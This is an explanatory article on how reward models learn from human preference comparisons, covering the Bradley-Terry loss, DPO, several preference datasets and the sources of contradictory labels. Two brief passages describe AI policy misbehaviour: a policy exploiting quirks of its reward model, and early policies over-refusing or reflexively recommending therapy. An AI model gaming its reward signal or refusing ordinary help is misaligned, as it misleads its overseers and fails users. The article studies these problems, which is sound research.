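# Contradictory preference data and conflicting safety objectives in reward modelling

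## How reward models learn from comparisons

A reward model is a language model that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how well people would like that response. Training an AI assistant can require scoring hundreds of thousands of responses, far more than a team of people could read, so developers use a reward model to score them instead. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers use it to make assistants more useful and less likely to help with something harmful.

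A reward model learns to score responses from comparisons in which people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert explains that people are asked to compare answers because they can tell which of two is better long before they could write the better one themselves. But comparisons can contradict one another. Two people may pick opposite winners from the same pair, and a response that wins on helpfulness may lose on safety. Training still reduces these judgments to one number per response, which doesn't show which consideration was outweighed.

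Suppose a parent asks an assistant what dose of fever medicine to give a small child. Response A declines to give medical advice. Response B gives general guidance on fever in children and refers the parent to the package label and a pharmacist. Response C states an exact dose. People would disagree about which response is best.

### Collecting preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response is better. The person or AI system that supplies the label is called the annotator. For the parent's question, an annotator might see responses B and C side by side and choose B.

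*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected comparisons for an early assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that gave two responses at every turn. The worker chose one, and the conversation continued from it. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest ones. They weighted the remaining comparisons equally, and there were no ties.

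For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI collected more pairs in each labelling session. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

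Annotators can also use graded scales, with steps such as "A much better" or "B slightly better". Lambert notes that almost everyone still reduces these ratings to a chosen and a rejected response before training. B is then recorded as chosen and A as rejected, whether the annotator found B slightly more polite or thought following A's advice could poison a child.

### From labels to scores

To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. To connect scores with labels they need an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

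$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its input is the reward gap, the difference between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

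Training then looks for scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

an average over all pairs in the dataset. Suppose the model currently gives B a score of 1.7 and C a score of 0.9. The gap is 0.8, so the model puts the chance that an annotator prefers B at 69%. If the label says B, the loss on this pair is 0.37. If it says C, the loss is 1.17. The size of the correction differs too: each training step changes the gap in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the other outcome, 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Surprising labels pull harder than expected ones, which matters a good deal once some of the surprising labels are mistakes.

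Only the reward gap appears in either formula. Add any constant c to the score of every response to one prompt, and it drops out:

$$\big(r(x,y_1)+c\big) - \big(r(x,y_2)+c\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

With c = 10, B scores 11.7 and C scores 10.9. The gap is still 0.8, so the predicted preference is still 69% and the loss is unchanged. The same holds if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and shows that equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences.

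So a score has no absolute meaning. If a response to the fever question and a poem about a goldfish both get 1.7, people don't necessarily like them equally. A particular score doesn't mark a response as safe enough to send, either. All three answers to the parent could be dangerous, and the comparisons would still only rank them. The InstructGPT paper shifted its scores so that answers written by its own labelers averaged zero, but that is a convention, since any other zero would have fitted the labels equally well.

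Bai and colleagues checked whether the gaps match real preferences by grouping pairs by reward gap and counting how often people had chosen the higher-scoring response. For a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the counts followed the Bradley-Terry curve closely. A model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together was slightly underconfident, as people agreed with its ordering a little more often than its gaps implied. These results are decent evidence that the formula describes an average over many pairs, but weaker evidence for its underlying idea that each response has one true quality which every annotator perceives with some noise. Lambert doubts that idea because preferences drift over time, depend on how the question is put, and can be circular, and because a single number has to represent honesty, tone, length and harmlessness all at once.

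### From scores to a policy

The language model that will become the assistant is the policy. In the last stage of RLHF it writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually one by the name of PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

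where π is the policy and π_ref is the model it started from. The second term measures how far the policy's responses have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model has only seen responses of a certain kind, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike them.

This problem has an exact solution. For the two fever responses it gives

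$$\frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi(C \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C \mid x)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,B) - r(x,C)}{\beta}\right)$$

Again, only the gap between the scores matters, so adding a constant to both changes nothing. But a smaller β magnifies the gap's effect. Suppose B and C were equally likely at the start and the gap is 0.8, which corresponds to 69% of annotators preferring B. With β = 0.4, the optimal policy produces B about seven times as often as C. With β = 0.1, it produces B about 3,000 times as often, so it almost never produces C, even though nearly a third of annotators did not prefer B. Real training runs only approximate this optimum, but they move towards it.

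Training can push a policy past the point where the reward model's scores are reliable. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained a policy against the first model and used the second as a check. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, which suggests the policy was exploiting quirks of the first model.

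Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation (DPO) from the solution above. DPO needs no separate reward model because it uses β log(π/π_ref), computed from the policy itself, as the score. Developers put this score into the same Bradley-Terry loss and fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, so contradictory labels also affect policies trained with DPO.

A judge model receives written criteria each time it evaluates a response, and it answers in words. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the judge must answer YES or NO to a prompt that covers, among other things, whether a response gives consequential advice "without modesty or care". Developers can change a judge's criteria by editing the prompt, whereas a reward model with a scalar output learns its criteria implicitly from training labels, so changing them requires new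 labels and retraining.

### HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and PRISM

Research on conflicting preferences often uses the same few public datasets. The oldest of the three that matter most here is Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), which comes from the crowdworker conversations described above. For the helpfulness part, about 118,000 comparisons, workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful response. For the harmlessness part, about 44,000 comparisons, they red-teamed the model, trying to provoke it into using abusive language or helping with a crime such as bank robbery. Here they chose the *more harmful* response to see how far the model would go. The other response therefore counts as the better one.

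The two parts come from different conversations, and no pair is labelled for both qualities. This separation allowed Anthropic researchers to train purely helpful assistants on the helpfulness comparisons alone for *Constitutional AI* (2022), as a starting point for other methods. It also means that the dataset has no examples of a single annotator weighing one quality against the other on the same two responses.

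Bai and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the worse response had a drawback. The harmlessness data showed what to avoid but almost nothing about what a good answer to a delicate question looks like, so a flat refusal was enough to score well. Some of their earlier policies recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure, which the researchers attributed to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Such a policy would always give the parent response A.

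*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), from Peking University, labels each pair of responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its 28 annotators, working with suggestions from GPT-4, first marked each response as safe or unsafe, using 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. They then compared the two responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also gave a single overall preference that traded the two off. In one published example, both responses comply with a request for the best way to hack a government database and both count as severe harm, but the annotators preferred the first for helpfulness and the second for harmlessness. In another, about bribing an official, the response that warns against it and suggests a lawyer wins on both measures. Under the annotation guidelines, the two preferences are expected to differ on dangerous requests, because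 a more accurate and complete set of bomb-making instructions, for example, is less safe.

Ji and colleagues used the separate safe/unsafe labels to train a second model that scores harm, with zero at the border between safe and unsafe. Comparisons alone cannot provide this fixed point.

Ji and colleagues count 166,800 items of preference data, while *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) counts 83,400 entries, each with one question and two responses. The second figure is half the first, so the gap may come only from a different way of counting. The choice of prompts is a more serious limit. Language models wrote more than three quarters of them, under instructions to break a safety guideline. The designers were not looking for innocent questions with risky answers, like the parent's. The responses also come from small models, with seven or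 eight billion parameters. Researchers still use both datasets. For example, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) relies on HH-RLHF and a 10,000-sample version of PKU-SafeRLHF.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating of a model's answer to a profile of the person who gave it. It covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, with encouragement to discuss values or controversial issues, and received no guidelines on what made a response good. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. These ratings can be converted into preference pairs, so that an answer rated 80 is preferred to one rated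 55.

Participants chose their own topics, so they rarely asked exactly the same question, but some questions recur. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues report that differences between people persisted even when they asked the same question. They also found that refusals lowered ratings, but the text features they tested, including refusals, explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

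### Three defensible rankings of the fever responses

Suppose three careful annotators rank the answers to the parent. One looks for the response that best answers the question, and another for the response least likely to lead to an overdose. The third also considers the child's safety, but thinks a parent who gets a refusal may guess the dose.

| What the annotator puts first | Ranking, best to worst | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
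|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full answer to the question | C, B, A | B | C | C |
| No contribution to an overdose | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| The child's safety, with a guessing parent in mind | B, A, C | B | B | A |

None of them is being careless. The second and third share a goal but disagree about A and B because they have different beliefs about what a parent does after a refusal.

Which response a labeler prefers can depend as much on the instructions as on the labeler. InstructGPT's labelers were told to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same labeler could follow both instructions and choose C over B in the first task and B over C in the second. The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines rank accuracy above everything else in the helpfulness comparison. The right dose of a children's fever medicine depends on the child's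 weight and the product's strength, and the parent mentioned neither. A labeler who notices this may rank C last even for helpfulness, while one who trusts the dose ranks it first.

Across the nine labels in the table, each pair has two votes one way and one the other. The labels are contradictory, meaning that no set of scores for A, B and C can satisfy all nine. Once the pairs are in a common format of chosen and rejected, they contain no record that the three annotators had different questions in mind.

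## Kinds of contradiction and how to tell them apart

Contradictory labels may come from careless mistakes, near-ties between responses or real disagreements about values, and each needs a different remedy. Labels can also agree perfectly when the goals behind them conflict, if labellers always sacrifice the same goal. We can determine exactly whether any scores could satisfy a given set of labels, but explaining why labellers chose those labels is harder and usually requires information that the dataset doesn't contain.

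### The cycle test

Each label for a given prompt defines an arrow from the worse response to the better one. Scores satisfy all the labels if every arrow leads from a lower score to a higher one. Such scores exist if and only if the arrows form no cycle, meaning that no route along them returns to its starting point.

The proof is short. Suppose there is a cycle $y_1 \to y_2 \to \dots \to y_k \to y_1$. Scores that satisfied every label would need

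$$r(y_1) < r(y_2) < \dots < r(y_k) < r(y_1),$$

and no number is smaller than itself. Now suppose there is no cycle. Let the score of each response be the number of arrows in the longest route that ends there. No route can pass through the same response twice, so this number is finite. If an arrow leads from u to v, any route ending at u can go one step further to v, so v scores at least one point more than u. These scores therefore satisfy every label.

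Suppose the labels on the fever responses are B over A, A over C and B over C. C wins no comparison, so it scores 0, while A scores 1 and B scores 2. If the labels are instead A over B, B over C and C over A, the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. A careful annotator could still produce that cycle. She might prefer A, the refusal, to B because she is thinking about overdoses, B to C because C ignores the child's weight, and C to A because a refusal leaves the parent with nothing.

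The shortest cycle has two arrows, one from a label ranking B over C and the other from a label ranking C over B. The nine labels from the three annotators contain such a cycle for every pair.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Judge*, apply the same test to the verdicts of judge models. Their arrows run from better to worse, but the direction doesn't matter because reversing every arrow in a cycle leaves a cycle. They point out that the chance of finding a cycle grows with the number of responses compared, so cycle rates from datasets with different numbers of responses per prompt aren't comparable. A typical HH-RLHF comparison is the only one for its prompt, and a single arrow can't form a cycle, so finding no cycles there would mean very little.

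The Bradley-Terry model requires preferences to be consistent in strength as well as order. It equates the reward gap between two responses with the log-odds of a preference (the logarithm of the chance of preferring one response divided by the chance of preferring the other). If 73% of people prefer B to A and 73% prefer A to C, each gap is 1. Gaps add up, so the gap between B and C must be 2, which means 88% must prefer B to C. If only 69% do, the majority order B, A, C still contains no cycle, but no scores can reproduce all three percentages. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that scores can reproduce the percentages if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. In this example, they sum to 1 + 1 − 0.8 = 1.2.

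### Consistent labels can drop a constraint

Suppose every label favours the more helpful response: C over B, B over A and C over A. The labels form no cycle, and scores of 2 for C, 1 for B and 0 for A satisfy all three. But harmlessness favours the opposite response each time, so all three are conflict pairs, meaning pairs on which two objectives favour different responses. If the developers also wanted the assistant never to state a dose without knowing the child's weight, a reward model that fits these labels perfectly has dropped that constraint. Consistent data therefore does not prove that every constraint survived. Cleaning can even cause the loss, because deleting every label that favoured the safer response removes the constraint along with the cycles.

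Detecting this requires a separate label for each objective. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) sort pairs of responses by whether the principles agree, conflict or favour neither response. In one of their examples of conflict, "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful reply, but "See a doctor" better refers people to experts. They also measure *principle supremacy*, the share of conflicts between two principles in which the overall label favours the same response as a given principle. In the fever labels above, helpfulness has a supremacy of 100% over harmlessness.

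A figure of 100% can be appropriate. Buyl and colleagues note that the European Union's prohibition of torture is absolute, while freedom of expression can give way to public safety. The measure shows which principle takes priority, but someone still has to decide which one should. The measure also depends on who supplies the separate labels. Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF against 21 principles, so their count of conflicts, roughly 15–20% of pairs, reflects GPT-4o's reading of those principles.

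### Six cases

| Case | Fever example | Information that would reveal it | What the remedy depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling mistake | An annotator means to choose B and clicks C | A repeat label and the annotator's reason | Whether the annotator withdraws the label |
| Near-tie | An annotator must choose between B and a lightly reworded copy of B | A tie option or a strength rating | Whether the small difference matters |
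| Disagreement between people | One annotator always prefers B to C, another always prefers C | Repeat labels with the annotator's identity | Whether they differ over facts or values |
| Inconsistency within one person | An annotator clearly prefers B on Monday and C on Thursday | A repeat label from the same person | What changed in between, such as wording, order or attention |
| Conflict between objectives | C answers more fully, A carries less risk of an overdose | A label per objective | Which objective should win here |
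| Incompatible constraints | Each of A, B and C breaks one of two rules | A wider set of responses | Whether a response exists that obeys both |

Mistakes are easiest to identify with the annotator's help. For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a reason for every label. At least a month later they judged all the reasons, including their own, with the names removed. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason. In one pair, the first sentence said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second that they could cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later rejected her own reasoning, although two of the other three accepted it. This check is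 less reliable for preference pairs, because the annotator's taste may have changed in the meantime.

Near-ties and inconsistency both appear as changed labels when the same person judges a pair again. Strength ratings help somewhat to tell them apart. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response in 17 of 29 cases where they had first called it slightly better, and in 34 of 46 where they had called it much better. With samples this small, chance could easily explain the difference. Some of the strong preferences also did not last the three days.

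Forcing annotators to choose between near-ties can create cycles. Suppose an annotator sees no difference between A and B or between B and C, but prefers C to A. If she must choose in the first two pairs and picks at random, a quarter of the time she will choose A over B and B over C, which forms a cycle with her preference for C over A. If she can mark ties instead, those two pairs record no preference and the cycle doesn't arise. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey of how economists test choices for consistency, reports a theorem that fits this case: a person's strict preferences contain no cycle exactly when they could come from someone who maximises a single quantity but overlooks small differences in it.

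Some changed labels reflect no real preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one PRISM participant had rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They call this a *non-attitude* and would exclude or downweight such labels. Another participant rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues think this person formed an opinion on the spot each time, finding the answer balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. For such cases, they recommend improving the question and interpreting the ratings cautiously. Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the content, and carelessness would explain the two ratings alone equally well. Asking again with different wording, or with the two responses in the opposite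 order, would show whether the label depends on the presentation.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) examines disagreement between people by considering two annotators who each label an item twice. If both change their labels, the item is probably ambiguous. If only one does, that annotator probably had a momentary lapse. If each repeats their own label and the two differ, the disagreement is stable, but one of them may still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, both annotators consider sarcasm offensive, but one consistently fails to notice it. Similarly, an annotator who believes that C's dose suits every child will choose C every time. Correct information would change that label, but whether a parent has a right to a direct answer is a question of values. The paper recommends one shared label when most of the variation comes from difficult items,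 and a model of individual annotators when most comes from stable differences between people. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds unclear prompts as a cause of disagreement. When a prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server, one response described the model as a server and another displayed a command prompt. Both readings of the prompt are valid, and a clearer request would have removed the disagreement.

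The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse, but a conflict pair involves two responses, while incompatible constraints involve every response available. Suppose one rule requires the answer to explain how to work out the dose, and another forbids stating a dose without the child's weight and the product's strength. A and B break the first rule, and C breaks the second. Now add response D, which explains how to find the child's weight in the table on the package and measure out the amount listed there. D obeys both rules, so they were incompatible only when there were no responses besides A, B and C. A and C are still a conflict pair, because adding D doesn't change which of them is more helpful or which is safer.

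Writing a response like D is one way to deal with a conflict. Another is to discard conflict pairs, but Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, found that excluding them indiscriminately can lose useful training information. Neither approach helps if the first rule demands an exact dose in the first reply. The parent hasn't given the child's weight, so no reply can obey both rules, and someone has to change or rank them. Finding one response that satisfies both constraints proves they are compatible, but failing to find one doesn't prove they conflict unless the wording of the rules already excludes such a response.

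Incompatible constraints may not show up in the labels. Suppose the only responses are C and a copy of C with ten times the dose. C is better on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the labels contain no conflict pair and no cycle, even though both responses break the second rule.

### What a pooled label hides

Suppose 20% of a large group of annotators choose C over B. They may have slipped, or they may think a worried parent deserves an exact answer. Let m be the share of people who really prefer C, and let ε be the chance that anyone accidentally picks the response they didn't mean to. The share of labels for C is then

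$$m(1-\varepsilon) + (1-m)\varepsilon.$$

If 20% of annotators choose response C over response B, it could be that nobody prefers C and annotators pick the wrong response by mistake 20% of the time. The same result would occur if 20% prefer C and nobody makes mistakes, or if 12.5% prefer C and annotators make mistakes 10% of the time. Adding annotators would make the 20% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is correct. A single pooled label, "B over C", is even less informative because it doesn't record that anyone chose C.

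We can get the missing equation by having each annotator label the same comparison twice and recording who gave each label. If slips are independent, the chance that one person's two labels differ is 2ε(1−ε), which is 32%, 0% and 18% under the three explanations, so they are easy to tell apart. But a person who misreads C's dose the same way both times will look like a principled supporter of C. To detect the mistake, we would have to ask for their reason, or tell them the correct dose and collect a new label.

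Pooling can also hide or create cycles. If the three annotators of the fever responses vote on each pair, their two-arrow cycles disappear and the result is the order B, A, C. Now suppose their rankings were A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, so checking the annotators one by one would find no error, but the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives such cycles less weight when the vote on their weakest pair is close to even, which is sensible because a few changed votes could break them.

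### Unstated exceptions and different instructions

Suppose the guidelines tell annotators to prefer responses that state no dose. A second parent gives the child's weight, copies out the dosing table from the package and asks which row applies. Several annotators break the written rule by preferring the response that names the row and its dose. They choose the same response when asked again later, give the same reason, and depart from the rule only when the parent has supplied the weight, so the rule was missing an exception.

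The cycle test can't detect this, because the two parents sent different prompts and no arrow connects responses to different prompts. Buyl and colleagues would count the labels as arbitrary if all the listed principles favoured the other response, even though the fault would be a principle missing from the list. A single label that departs from the rule looks just like a slip, so developers need several prompts with the same feature to find the exception. They can then add the exception to the rule, or leave it out because the simpler rule is easier to check, and tell the annotators that they have done so.

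In another hard case, a conflict between objectives looks like a stable disagreement between people when the only evidence is the annotators' identities and repeat labels. One annotator has instructions to put helpfulness first and another to put harmlessness first. They label B and C in opposite ways, which creates a two-arrow cycle, and both repeat their labels a week later. If they swapped instructions, they might swap labels too, as OpenAI's labelers could when their priorities changed between training and evaluation. Recording the instructions with each label would reveal the conflict, and sorting the labels by instruction would remove the cycle.

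Contradictions are harder to diagnose when annotators have the same instructions but read them differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each annotator can be completely consistent, so repeat labels won't expose the difference. The researchers suggest interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria, or testing statistically whether the same item works differently for different groups. If the annotators read the word differently, the developers should fix the instructions. If they agree on its meaning and still choose differently, a reward model that represents several points of view may be appropriate.

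## How often annotators disagree, and why

Developers can measure disagreement only if they collect more than one label for the same item. Labels from different annotators show how often people disagree with each other, and labels from the same annotator at different times show how often a person changes their mind. Few public datasets include either kind of repeated label. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that PRISM assigned one participant to each conversation, so no two people rated the same item.

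### Raw agreement and agreement by chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It can be high even when the annotators agree on nothing important. Suppose two annotators each mark 100 responses as safe or unsafe:

| | Second annotator: safe | Second annotator: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: safe** | 80 | 10 |
| **First annotator: unsafe** | 10 | 0 |

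Their raw agreement is 80%, but they never agree that a response is unsafe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected if each annotator handed out the same number of each label at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Each annotator marks 90% of responses as safe, so $p_e$ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ = (0.80 − 0.82)/0.18 = −0.11. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these two agreed slightly less often than if each had picked ten unsafe responses at random. If each had marked half the responses as unsafe and they had still agreed on 80, κ would have been 0.6.

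Preference pairs have this problem less often. If the two responses appear in random order and the annotator must choose one, chance agreement is about 50%. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that human annotators' scores were consistent with domain experts' about 70% of the time, and AI annotators' about 64%. For two-way choices, those figures would correspond to a κ of only 0.40 and 0.28.

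Fleiss' kappa measures chance-corrected agreement among more than two annotators. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used it for four AI judges that labelled the same 2,400 responses. Disagreement about the labels had little effect on the preference pairs built from them. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' labels, 91.7% kept their direction and only 1.2% reversed. But AI judges can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that the pairs are right.

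### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* uses two datasets with several human labels per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, and three to five annotators scored both responses in each pair from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better. A version of Cohen's kappa that penalises larger disagreements more was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 had excluded pairs with high disagreement, so estimates of disagreement based on it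 would have been too low.

Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and recorded possible causes. A pair could have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Possible cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | A request to pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 or 53 words on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
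| Format | Lists or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | Whether to answer a question about physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
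| Both refuse, in different ways | A question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | A wrong algorithm for a number theory problem | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotation errors. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages. With a sample of only 50 pairs, a share of 20% could easily be 11% or 33% in the full dataset. The researchers also disagreed among themselves about the causes, with a κ of just under 0.6. More importantly, they looked for causes only in disputed pairs. Responses often differ in length, for example, and without the same count for undisputed pairs, readers can't tell whether length differences are more common where people disagree. The table also has no row for annotators who clicked the wrong response, since "errors" refers to mistakes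 in the responses. It shows that most disputed pairs contained a sensible reason to disagree, but annotators may have disagreed for other reasons.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) later gave firmer support for the role of taste. The study used Community Alignment, a dataset that records who gave each label, to estimate how strongly each annotator reacted to a given feature across many comparisons. Annotators' preferences between paragraphs and bulleted lists varied nearly twice as much as their preferences on any other feature. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A reward model trained on the pooled labels would favour lists for everyone.

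Disagreement about harm is harder to explain by who the annotators are. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. The scale ran from a question about the weather in Seattle to a request for help trafficking children. The researchers chose mostly borderline prompts, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents, so the dataset can't show how often people disagree about ordinary requests. People disagreed most about prompts of moderate to fairly high harm.

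Features of the prompts, such as a risk to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Li and colleagues argue that the traits still matter because they improve the model's fit and because most of the variation was between prompts. But a developer couldn't reliably predict an individual's ratings from a demographic profile.

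### Reward gaps on disputed pairs

If people are split over a pair, its reward gap should be small. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models behave this way by training them on the two datasets, using either the majority label for each pair or every individual label, and comparing the gaps on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The models gave disputed pairs gaps similar to those of undisputed pairs, even when trained on every label.

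One of these models predicted the average 1–5 scores in HelpSteer2. The average gap between its scores for two responses was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. Each gap is the higher score minus the lower, so even random errors would give a positive average. For this model, "similar" is a slight exaggeration, since the gap for diverging pairs is about halfway between the gaps for clear wins and ties. But the gap rose to 1.34 on pairs where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, so it was wider when the dispute was more serious. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model that others had already trained, did no better with ties in MultiPref. On average, it gave the response it scored higher a 76% chance of winning in tied pairs, against 84% in pairs with a clear winner.

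A policy trained on such scores would learn to take one side of a dispute almost as firmly as it learns to avoid a response that everyone dislikes. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

Disagreement between people is harder to interpret if each person is also inconsistent, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri and colleagues, argues that many are. They searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They measured similarity by converting each prompt into a vector with a language model and computing the cosine similarity of the vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Pairs had to reach 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, which has no repeated prompts. They called a pair inconsistent if its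 two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |

On these figures, the typical PRISM annotator appeared to contradict themselves on more than half of their matched pairs, and the typical PluriHarms annotator on about a third. Not all of these are real contradictions, because many of the matched items didn't deserve equal scores.

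In PRISM, participants rated a model's response, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the rest, the participant may have liked one answer better. The median of 56% is also hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. A few people with many consistent pairs could explain the difference, but an appendix suggests another explanation. It lists 43,933 matched PRISM pairs at the same similarity cut-off, and 55% of them are inconsistent, which is close to the median. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) explains that PRISM's opening answers come from 21 models and that any two answers can form a preference pair. With up to four answers to each opening message, 8,011 conversations would yield up to about 48,000 such pairs. The larger pool therefore probably consists mostly of different answers to the same message, which participants rated to show their preferences.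 If the median comes from this pool, it mainly measures ordinary preferences.

The most convincing PRISM evidence is a set of 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical but the scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of these cases to the lack of any real preference, such as a thank-you message that got 100 once and 50 another time. In another 14, they thought the person had formed an opinion on the spot. In four, they suspected that the person had misread the response, such as one that merely repeated the user's question and got scores of 47 and 1. The remaining case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view. These cases show that people contradict themselves, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Some of the differences may also be due to the other answers on display, since participants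 saw several opening answers together and might give the same greeting a lower score when a better one appears beside it.

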